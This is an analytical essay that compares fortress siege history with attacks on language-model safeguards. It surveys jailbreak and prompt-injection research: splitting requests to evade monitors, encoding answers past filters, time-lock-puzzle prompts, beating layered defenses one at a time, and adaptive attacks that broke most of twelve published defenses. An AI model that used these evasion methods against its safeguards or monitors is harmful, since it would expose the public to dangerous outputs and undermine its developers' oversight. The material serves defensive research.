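In 1885 the French chemist Eugène Turpin patented a form of picric acid that was stable enough to fire from a gun. Gunpowder shells had mostly burst on or near the surface. With the new filling and a delayed-action fuse, a shell could penetrate deep into a fort before exploding. France had been rebuilding its frontier defenses since 1874, and Lopez (2017), in *Forts*, counts 166 works between Verdun and Toul. Many were barely ten years old when the new shell made them obsolete.

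Engineers responded with thick concrete, steel turrets and, in Germany, dispersal. The German *Feste* spread its guns and infantry positions across the landscape and connected them with trenches or tunnels, so that no single wall was critical. This work was expensive and slow. Germany set aside more than 210 million marks for its eastern fortresses, began work in 1913 and had not finished when war broke out. Russia tried to modernize its army and its fortresses at the same time and, in Lopez's judgment, ended up with a weak offense and a weak defense.

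Belgium started late, so its chief engineer, Henri Brialmont, already knew about the new shells when he designed the twelve forts around Liège, and he built them in concrete. According to the War Dead Register, a Belgian history site, Fort Loncin dated from 1888, could withstand shells of up to 21 centimetres and never received the modernization it needed. The limit was sensible at the time, since the largest siege gun an army could move was 21 centimetres. By 1914 the Germans had a 42-centimetre howitzer, and a shell of the same shape and twice the width weighs eight times as much.

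The Germans reached Liège on 4 August 1914. They pushed infantry through the gaps between the forts, at heavy cost, and held the city by 7 August. History of War's *Siege of Liege, 5-16 August 1914 (Belgium)* reports that two forts had fallen before the first 42-centimetre howitzer arrived on 12 August, and that Fort Pontisse, its first target, was a wreck by 12.30 the next day. *August 15, 1914* records that on that day the nineteenth 42-centimetre shell to hit Loncin exploded in a magazine holding twelve tonnes of powder and left a crater 30 metres across. The last two forts surrendered without a fight on 16 August.

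Two forts fell before the giant howitzers arrived, so the howitzers can't be the whole explanation. German infantry was already inside the ring by then, and the forts could not support each other as their designer had intended. Observers in church towers sent coordinates to the forts' gunners, and Loncin's 550 men worked hard to prepare their fort, but the defenders could not thicken the concrete roofs during the bombardment.

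Namur fell the same way later that month. Antwerp, the fortress city where the Belgian army had taken refuge, held out from 28 September to 10 October, partly because the Germans sent fewer resources against it. British marines and sailors came to help, but there were too few to save the city. The twelve days still had some value because most of the Belgian field army escaped to the west.

In the east, the Germans took the Russian fortress of Kaunas in eleven days in 1915. They concentrated on three forts that the Russians had not yet modernized, and once those fell the garrison abandoned the rest. The Germans took Novogeorgievsk, near Warsaw, in ten days and captured 90,000 men. But the Austro-Hungarian fortress of Przemyśl withstood a Russian siege for over four months, until March 1915, even though half of its works were outdated. The old works were good enough because the Russians had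 started with too little heavy artillery and too few shells.

### Verdun

French commanders concluded from the Belgian disasters that forts were obsolete. They needed heavy guns for their field armies, so they took guns and men from the forts around Verdun. When the Germans attacked in February 1916, they captured Fort Douaumont, one of the strongest forts in the ring, within four days. Its concrete was thick, but a small party climbed in through an unguarded opening and found only a caretaker crew.

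General Philippe Pétain, who took charge of the defense of Verdun, ordered the forts rearmed and manned. Unlike the forts at Liège, they had received extra layers of concrete and sand, and the heaviest German shells could not destroy them. Fort Vaux fell in June after its garrison ran out of water. The Germans never took the city, and by most counts each side had more than 300,000 men killed, wounded or missing over about 300 days.

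Lopez concludes that forts worked when they were modern, fully gunned and fully manned. But Verdun also had a road open to the south, which the French used to bring in supplies and rotate tired divisions out of the line. The British and French attack on the Somme also did the job of a relief army, since the Germans called off their Verdun offensive shortly afterward, in July.

Even good concrete did not always protect a fort. In October 1916 French 400-millimetre guns pierced Fort Douaumont, which the Germans then held, and French infantry retook it the next day. In 1940 German airborne troops landed on top of Eben-Emael, a new Belgian fort near Liège, and disabled it within hours.

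### Was it repair or stronger walls?

It is tempting to conclude that defenders regained parity through active defense and that the strength of their walls hardly mattered. Sevastopol and Plevna support this, since men with shovels did better there than most bastioned fortresses ever had. Douaumont's easy capture supports it too. The full set of cases is less tidy:

| Place | Days | Main works | Rebuilding under attack | Supply route | Outcome |
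|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol, 1854–55 | 327 | Improvised earth | Constant | Open | Taken |
| Plevna, 1877 | 143 | Improvised earth | Constant | Open until October | Starved out |
| Liège, 1914 | 11 | Outdated concrete | Little | Cut | Taken |
| Antwerp, 1914 | 12 | Outdated forts | Little | Open | Taken |
| Przemyśl, 1914–15 | 133 | Half outdated | Some | Cut | Starved out |
| Verdun, 1916 | About 300 | Upgraded concrete | Constant | Open | Held |

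The three defenses that rebuilt constantly all lasted a long time, but they also had an open supply route for most or all of the siege. Six cases are too few to separate these two causes, and at Sevastopol the men and materials for the repairs came in by that route. Antwerp shows that an open route was not enough. Przemyśl held out mainly because the besiegers were poorly equipped. The contrast between Liège and Verdun is the strongest evidence against the claim that walls didn't matter, since the Germans had 42-centimetre howitzers at both.

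A simple model helps explain the pattern. Suppose a wall gives way after losing W units of strength, the besieger's guns remove d units a day, and the garrison restores r units each night. If r is at least d, the wall never gives way. Otherwise it lasts W ÷ (d − r) days. With W at 100 and d at 10, a wall without repair lasts 10 days. Doubling its thickness gives 20 days, while restoring 8 units a night to the original wall gives 50. If the besieger brings twice as many guns, d rises to 20, and the repaired wall lasts only about 8 days while the thick, unrepaired one lasts 10.

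Repair therefore helps far more than thickness when the garrison can nearly keep up with the damage, but not much once a new weapon has left it far behind. The garrisons had fallen far behind in this way at the château of Namur in 1695 and in the last days of Sevastopol, where the bombardment was also killing the men who did the repairs. At Liège, a few hits did more damage than any garrison could have repaired. Verdun's thick roofs gave its defenders time to do everything else, and those roofs were the product of maintenance in the decades before the war. So active defense explains much of the recovery, but it worked only behind walls that the guns of the day could not quickly destroy.

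### Does technology set a balance at all?

Scholars of war disagree about whether to describe this history as a series of swings between offense and defense. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that it is sometimes easier to take territory than to hold it, and that technology and geography largely determine when. He proposed measuring the balance by how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defense is cheap, states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbors. Stephen Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war becomes more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. His measure of the balance included military doctrine, social structure and alliances as well as weapons.

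Jack Levy complained in 1984 that writers used the idea of an offense-defense balance in too many incompatible ways for it to explain much. Keir Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the common rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. He examined railways, the improved artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that the rule was a poor guide to who won and that beliefs about the balance had little influence on leaders' decisions to go to war. Stephen Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory*, argued that how armies use their forces matters more than which weapons they hold. His main case was the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through trenches that should have held according to a theory based on technology.

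The fortress cases partly support each side of the debate. The 42-centimetre howitzer changed what attackers could do at Liège, much as Jervis would expect. But the same weapon produced a different result at Verdun, where Fort Douaumont was captured with few losses because of a staffing decision. Technology seems to have limited what attackers and defenders could achieve, and within those limits organization and supply mattered a great deal.

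Glaser and Kaufmann, whose cost ratio carries over most easily to language models, partly answered this objection by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. They also measured the balance between particular opponents, not for a whole era. An experiment that sets an adaptive attacker against a static defense doesn't meet the assumption about both sides, because only the attacker is doing its best. It can show how quickly a neglected safeguard fails, but not where the balance lies between an attacker and a developer who both keep adapting.

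### Where language models differ from fortresses

Vauban's method spread across Europe, but every army that used it had to dig its own trenches, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak can share it ready to use. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and ten more people adopt it each day. If the developer blocks it after five days, 50 people have used it, at an average cost of $200 each. After 100 days, there are 1,000 users and the average is $10. Fast repair therefore raises the average cost per user, even when it comes too late to stop the first one. An attacker who keeps the jailbreak private may avoid detection for longer, but bears the whole cost.

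Totleben had to mend each parapet separately, whereas a developer that has trained a better classifier can install it on every hosted copy of a model within hours. Developing the repair may take longer, and it may block more legitimate work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Downloaded open-weight models get no repairs, so their safeguards are more static than a fortress with a garrison to mend it.

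A besieging army was impossible to miss and had to stay in place for weeks, so Totleben could see where the trenches were heading and build defenses to meet them. Someone attacking a language model can stop for a month, open a new account, or practice privately on a downloaded model before trying the hosted one. The developer's best means of spotting an attack is its record of requests, where a patient attacker's requests may look like anyone else's. Attackers also lose less when they fail. A failed assault at Plevna killed thousands, while a failed prompt usually costs a few cents and perhaps leads to the loss of an account.

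A fortress designer could add guns without turning away townspeople, and a governor could shut the gates during a siege. A developer has to keep serving the public during an attack, so even small error rates matter. If a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

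The French could also retake Douaumont, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has it. A safeguard that fails for only an hour may still have failed completely if the model gives a harmful enough answer in that time.

Relief is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to language models, because no army will drive the attackers off and no campaigning season limits their attacks. But while a safeguard holds, other people can make the knowledge it protects less dangerous. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the maintainers could use the delay to fix them. For biological weapons, governments could improve disease surveillance and vaccines, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. Police might also arrest a persistent attacker, which is closer to the original meaning of relief. All of these measures depend on people outside the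 company that runs the safeguard, just as Turin depended on Prince Eugene in 1706.

### Four predictions

The fortress cases suggest four predictions about language models, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

1. Unattended defenses fall on a predictable schedule. Landau's three sieges, which lasted between 35 and 84 days, are a warning not to take "schedule" too literally. But competent attackers with similar access should break the same static safeguard at roughly similar cost, and almost always succeed. A static defense that kept resisting well-funded adaptive attackers would count against this.

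2. Depth and repair raise the price. Attackers should need noticeably more time or money against several layers than against one, and more again when the developer repairs what they break. If new layers all miss the same attacks, or each repair merely sends attackers to an equally cheap alternative, the prediction fails.

3. Parity can be lost to a new means of attack. The cost to break should sometimes drop suddenly for many models at once, as it did for forts after 1885, including models whose safeguards had held up well against older methods. Slow, steady change in the cost would suggest that the history of artillery is a poor guide.

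4. Delay helps only if someone uses it. Months of resistance should reduce harm where people fix software, prepare for outbreaks or catch attackers in the meantime. Where nobody does, a safeguard that lasts six months should mostly postpone the same harm by six months.

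## What theory proves about the attacker's advantage

The first prediction, that unattended safeguards almost always fail, rests on the familiar argument that a defender has to handle every input correctly, while an attacker needs only one that works. Developers can't check every input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

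But this asymmetry doesn't show that attacks are easy. Encryption has it too. An eavesdropper needs only one key out of 2¹²⁸, yet a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. Encryption holds because a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right key. An attacker can often learn a good deal from a language model's responses to failed prompts, since a partial answer or a milder refusal shows which change helped. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on how common working prompts are, how much the attacker learns from each failure and what the attacker loses by it. Most of the impossibility theorems address only whether a working prompt exists, or whether a filter could recognize it.

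### Rare behavior and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the badly behaved source has a small weight, α.

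The attacker writes sentences that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence is evidence that the text comes from the bad source, so the model gives that source more and more weight when it predicts what comes next, until the bad source dominates.

If each sentence supplies at least β units of evidence on average, the attacker needs a prompt of about (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β sentences, where α is the behavior's weight and ε is how far the model's behavior may still differ from the bad source's. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker needs 3.5 sentences to bring out a behavior with a weight of one in a million, and 4.9 for one in a billion. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer therefore adds about 1.4 sentences to the prompt.

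Other defenses do little better in this framework. A developer could generate 1,000 answers to every prompt and return only the best-behaved one. That takes 1,000 times as much computation, and the attacker again needs to add only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt. Placing fixed instructions to behave well before every conversation helps more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of the instructions.

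Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained a copy to express a disagreeable personality and fed its sentences to the original. The original began to behave the same way after about three sentences. A standard set of good-behavior instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem requires a bad component that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest of the model sentence after sentence. This is a stronger condition than a nonzero probability of producing bad text, since language models give almost any string a nonzero probability. Nobody can extract such a component from a real model, so the experiment used a retrained copy as a stand-in. Prompts also bring out a disagreeable tone much more easily than accurate technical instructions, so a model might write like a reckless chemist but get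 the chemistry wrong.

A real attacker can probably find suitable text, since open-weight models are easy to retrain. The theorem, however, covers only a model with fixed parameters, without the classifiers or account bans that a real defender can add. It is a strong reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but it doesn't establish what happens to a service with several safeguards.

### Harmless parts and disguised answers

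Filters also have theoretical limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against filters designed to assess what a text means.

The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text how the program will behave, so no filter can recognize all malicious code. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious filter could also block every program it can't verify as safe, though this would frustrate programmers.

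Their second argument is that a user can disguise a harmful answer by telling the model to scramble it with a rule that only the user knows how to reverse. Any innocent-looking output could then be a scrambled harmful one, so a filter that reads only outputs must either block everything or let some harmful answers through. This assumes that the model can apply the rule reliably and that the filter doesn't know the rule, although the user has to put it somewhere in the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that read the request and the answer together.

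In the third argument, the user splits a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own, asks for each openly in a separate conversation and assembles the answers. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that also appear in legitimate software. In the extreme case, a service that could return only two different answers might still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. But at eight bits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to regenerate exactly the same text in each.

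The attacker must also know how the parts fit together. An experienced programmer may already know this, but a novice trying to build a biological weapon, the person developers most want to stop, probably doesn't. Splitting a task is therefore most useful to people who need the least help, unless the model also supplies the plan, which Glukhov and colleagues think may sometimes be possible.

Splitting a harmful request over several turns can defeat a monitor even within one conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) spread requests over four turns and had a monitor reread the whole conversation after each one. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average across six open-weight models, and the monitor missed 88% of the successful attacks. The monitor combined its evidence using a rule proven to detect a change nearly as fast as possible. But the proof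 assumes that harmful turns look more suspicious than ordinary ones, and splitting the requests had removed most of that difference.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, and not expect a better filter to solve it. A developer can at least compare all the conversations on one account. An attacker can use several accounts to avoid this, but that takes extra money or effort.

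### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that a filter can fail even if it reads the entire prompt. Their main theorem is that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle exists.

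A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. In the paper's version, the solver squares a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so more computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a million and n is about 2,000 binary digits long, the solver needs a million steps and the maker needs only a few thousand.

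The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits. Text generators normally use random digits to choose among plausible next words, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using the puzzle's digits instead. The model works backward from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, which the filter doesn't have time to do, and carries out the request.

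The assumption about speed is realistic, because developers want filters that take little compute to run on every request. A filter as powerful as the model would also need someone to make sure it is safe. The assumption about the model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". Their theorem shows that prompt filters can't protect every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by concluding that there will always be a way through.

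The gap between filter and model does exist in practice, though. Quanta Magazine also describes a follow-up study in which researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots by encoding them so that the model could decode them but the filter couldn't.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filtering answers, which holds even for filters that do more computation than the model but assumes that harm itself is hard to recognize. Their example of such harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, and plain instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to that case. Both theorems concern filters outside the model. Classifiers that read the model's internal signals may avoid these limits, because they can reuse computation the model has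 already done.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives another impossibility proof, based on geometry, for wrappers that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. It shows that no wrapper can at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result strictly safe. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 in order of danger, and everything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 isn't strictly safe.

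A single borderline prompt is a minor failure, but under further assumptions about how steeply danger rises near the boundary, Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts survives. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer. But real classifiers do make abrupt jumps, letting one request through and blocking a slightly worse one. The theorem explicitly does not cover classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, safety training or human review, so it applies to few of the defenses that large developers rely on.

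### Guarantees for the defender

Some theorems favor the defender. One type, called a certificate, proves that no attack of a stated kind and size can succeed. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) designed one against a common attack of the time, which added a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request.

The erase-and-check method deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens to the end, one of the 20 shortened versions must be the original request. The method therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original request by itself. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of harmful requests in the test set, and the method passed 97% of safe ones.

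The guarantee requires far more computation if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. The defender then has to try deleting every possible combination of up to 20 tokens, and a prompt of 100 tokens has more than 5 × 10²⁰ of them. The guarantee also assumes that the prompt still contains the original harmful request, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request as a story, because no deletion recovers the original.

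Certificates cover so little in language mainly because someone writing to a chatbot can change every word. They became popular in image recognition, where an attacker usually wants the altered picture to look unchanged, so it makes sense for a certificate to cover only alterations up to a certain size.

Pratap and colleagues tested defenses on six models, using 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent language. On average, 13.3% of attacks succeeded without any defense and 13.2% succeeded with erase-and-check, however much of the prompt it deleted. Across five defenses, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defense, so nearly all the successes came from the other two. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well.

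One of the five was SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote. It raised the attack success rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 model from 24% to 38%. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once some number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success declines gradually as more characters change, and proposes a certificate based on probabilities. The new certificate is more realistic for gibberish jailbreaks, but jailbreaks that rely on a persuasive story remain persuasive with a few typos.

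Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtained a bound that holds for every possible prompt by restricting the model's subject rather than the attack. They run a small guide model alongside the main one, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the attacker can't influence it. The system returns an answer only if the main model assigns it a probability that isn't too far above the guide's.

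The chance of producing any particular answer is then at most 2^(kN) × T × G, where N is the answer's length in tokens, T is how many times the system may try, G is the probability that the guide gives the answer, and k is a tolerance that the operator sets. If k is 4, T is 1, and the guide gives each token of a 50-token off-topic answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, the bound is 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 2⁻³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

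This could work well for a shop's customer service bot. But the bound applies to one exact wording at a time, and dangerous instructions can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Adding up the bounds over all of them is intractable, so Emde and colleagues certify against a finite list of examples. A general assistant would also need a guide trained on chemistry and biology, and that guide would assign fairly high probability to some dangerous answers.

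### Guarantees about actions

The strongest guarantees apply to agents, which are models that use tools to do things like send email or move files. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page that an agent may read, which is called prompt injection. The defender wants to make sure that those instructions can't cause an action.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a security policy before each action.

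*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) ranks sources of text by trust, with the operator's instructions at the top and web pages at the bottom. Anything derived from several sources takes the rank of the least trusted one. A monitor written in ordinary code permits an action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations of a small version of the system, found no exception to this rule, and proved that the result extends to longer chains of inputs. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so sabotage by the model's supplier wouldn't give it any authority to act.

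Shkolnikov could only measure how well the system protected the text of its answers. The system resisted 94% of fixed injection attacks, while the unprotected model resisted 27%. Against adaptive attackers with ten attempts per scenario, it resisted 87%, in a small test of 30 scenarios for each type of attacker. The successful attacks changed the task or format, for instance by getting the model to write a haiku instead of a summary, and none triggered an action.

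Even for actions, the guarantee depends on how good the policy is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses for agents, points out that such systems can miss any hazard the rules don't cover. Some check each step separately, so they may also miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

These designs don't stop a model from revealing harmful knowledge. Simple software can check who authorized an action before it runs, without understanding the text. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker is the user, who is entitled to ask questions and receive answers. The harm is in the answer itself, so some safeguard has to judge what the answer means, and none of these systems can guarantee that it judges correctly. A developer can apply the authorization check to knowledge only crudely, by withholding a whole subject from accounts it hasn't vetted, and even then a classifier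 has to recognize the subject.

### What bans and layers do to the cost

The impossibility theorems leave out the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt gets the account banned with probability q. Otherwise, the attacker tries again with the same probabilities. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q).

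| Success per attempt | Ban per failure | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts | Average bans before success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 61% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 1 |

Bans make the attacker pay for replacement accounts, but they don't change the average number of attempts needed to succeed, which is 1,000 in the first two rows. If an attempt costs two cents and an account $20, the attacker in the first row spends about $240 on average to succeed. The attacker in the second row spends about $2,040, nearly all of it on accounts. A developer can raise the attacker's costs further by making accounts harder to get, for example by checking identities.

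In the last row, the attacker has adapted enough to succeed ten times as often, so a single account gives even odds. Practicing on a downloaded model is valuable because the attacker can learn there without being banned. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the developer bans accounts one at a time. A developer that can link ten accounts to one person may ban them all at once, in which case the 61% is too high.

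Layers work by reducing p. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let 0.1% through if their failures are independent, as in the first row, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before an account is banned is 9% in the first case and 92% in the second.

Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses can account for most of the attacks that get through. Suppose 1% of attacks get past all three layers because of a shared weakness, and the layers fail independently on the rest, so that each still misses 10% overall. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, roughly ten times the figure for full independence, and an adaptive attacker will look for the 1% that exploit the shared weakness.

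The attacker can also save effort by beating the layers one at a time. If each layer takes ten attempts to pass on average, passing three independent layers at once by luck takes 1,000 attempts. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep what worked against one layer while changing the rest, the total may be only about 30. Developers therefore have good reason not to reveal which safeguard blocked a request.

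Shkolnikov combines stripping commands out of untrusted text with labeling the text by source, and reports that the two protections fail on different attacks, so each can stop some that the other misses. The evidence is thin, however, because stripping alone stopped every attack when the components were tested separately, with 12 cases per condition.

### Does more investment favor the defender?

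All of these calculations hold the two sides' effort fixed. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software to argue that growing investment by both sides first favors the attacker and later the defender. In an invasion, a small defending army leaves gaps along the border, and as both armies grow, the attacker can at first exploit those gaps better. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

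A simplified version of the software case follows the same pattern. Suppose a safeguard has 20 weaknesses. The attacker and the defender search separately, and each finds any given weakness with probability s. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker needs to find a weakness that the defender missed. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − s(1 − s))²⁰.

| Share of weaknesses each side finds | Attacker's chance of success |
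|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If this describes jailbreaks, the long streak of successful attacks may correspond to the middle of the table, and further spending by both sides could eventually favor defenders. Whether it does depends on three conditions.

The number of weaknesses has to be manageable. If there were 20,000 instead of 20, an attacker who found 99% of them would still have about 200 that an equally thorough defender had missed. The number of individual jailbreak prompts is practically unlimited, but a retrained classifier can block a whole family of them, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5. The theoretical model applies better if there are a few dozen families than if every new wording is a separate weakness.

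Developers also have to consider what a repair takes away from users. Fixing a bug in ordinary software usually takes away nothing, but Anthropic's repair added false positives. A developer may therefore stop well short of 99%, even if it knows how to go further.

Finally, the defender has to keep searching for weaknesses. If it stops after finding half of the 20 and the attacker goes on to find nearly all of them, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. Every static defense, including the safeguards on an open-weight model after release, is in this position, so more investment by attackers only makes it less secure.

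Davies reported that the newer of two models took longer to break, which is what an attacker would see in the lower half of the table. The longer time could equally mean that the defender had greatly outspent a small team of testers.

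## Experiments in which the attacker adapts and the defense does not

In theory, an attacker who keeps searching for weaknesses should nearly always beat a defense that doesn't change. Researchers test this by freezing a defense and giving an attacker time to break it. Most of the published defenses tested this way failed badly. The strongest commercial models did better, and some attacks that got past a safeguard also made the model's answers worse.

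### How the experiments work

Researchers install a published defense and leave it unchanged throughout the experiment. They give the attacker a list of goals, such as getting the model to answer forbidden questions, and define what counts as success. The attacker usually knows how the defense works, because a defense that relies on secrecy stops working once its design leaks.

The attacker, who may be a person or a program, proposes several inputs, scores the defended model's responses, and revises the most promising inputs. These steps repeat until an input works or the attacker reaches the limit on attempts, which ranges from about a dozen to many hundreds per goal. Some attackers can inspect the model's parameters, while others see only the text it returns.

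Researchers first used this design on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Slight changes to a picture can make such a program mislabel it, and many teams published defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke a series of these defenses with attacks tailored to each one. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion applied simple adaptive attacks to leading language models in 2024.

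Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most people who design defenses for language models have ignored this history. These designers test against a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. Testing is also harder for text than for images. Algorithms that need little compute reliably find the changes that fool an image classifier, but the automated attacks on language models are slow and often do worse than skilled people. A language model defense may therefore survive an automated attack only because the attack was weak.

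### Twelve defenses that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses of four types in a study they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a computer search has tuned to prevent harmful answers. Training defenses train the model further on examples of attacks. Filters use separate classifiers to detect attacks. A fourth type of defense relies on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign that the text contains instructions. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent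 takes the same actions.

| Defense | Type | Meant to stop | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
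| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | Prompt injection | 89% |

Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table's results for the filters, MELON, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers used different goals for different defenses and chose whichever attack they thought would work best.

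The researchers could choose from four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes would help. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting closer to the goal. The third used a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per goal. The fourth was a crowd of people. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without defeating the defense.

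PIGuard and Data Sentinel were the clearest exceptions to the 90% pattern. Knowing how the defense worked made attacks on MELON more successful. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

The results also depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack with no added defense, but the search succeeded against it 75% of the time. With a defense added, the search's success rate ranged from 47% for Spotlighting to 81% for Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect that more computing power would raise these rates, but they didn't show this.

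The study also left out one family of defenses, which includes CaMeL. These systems work only for some tasks, but they plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, so most of the attacks in the test would have been certain to fail. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how defenses break, but it means the twelve defenses tested aren't a sample of everything available.

The study was designed to test whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take, but it does report how many queries the automated search needed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no defense, the median successful attack took 13 queries. Most defenses raised that to between 14 and 30, and PIGuard raised it to 46. These medians leave out the goals on which the search failed, but a program can send 46 queries quickly. PIGuard also made Gemini less useful, as it completed only 39% of its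 ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters didn't solve the problem either. That fits the earlier arithmetic about layers that share a weakness, since three of the four filters are small classifiers of the same design, trained on similar collections of known attacks.

### The human competition

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and set 40 challenges across ten models and five defenses. The entrants broke every challenge without knowing which defense they faced, or whether there was one.

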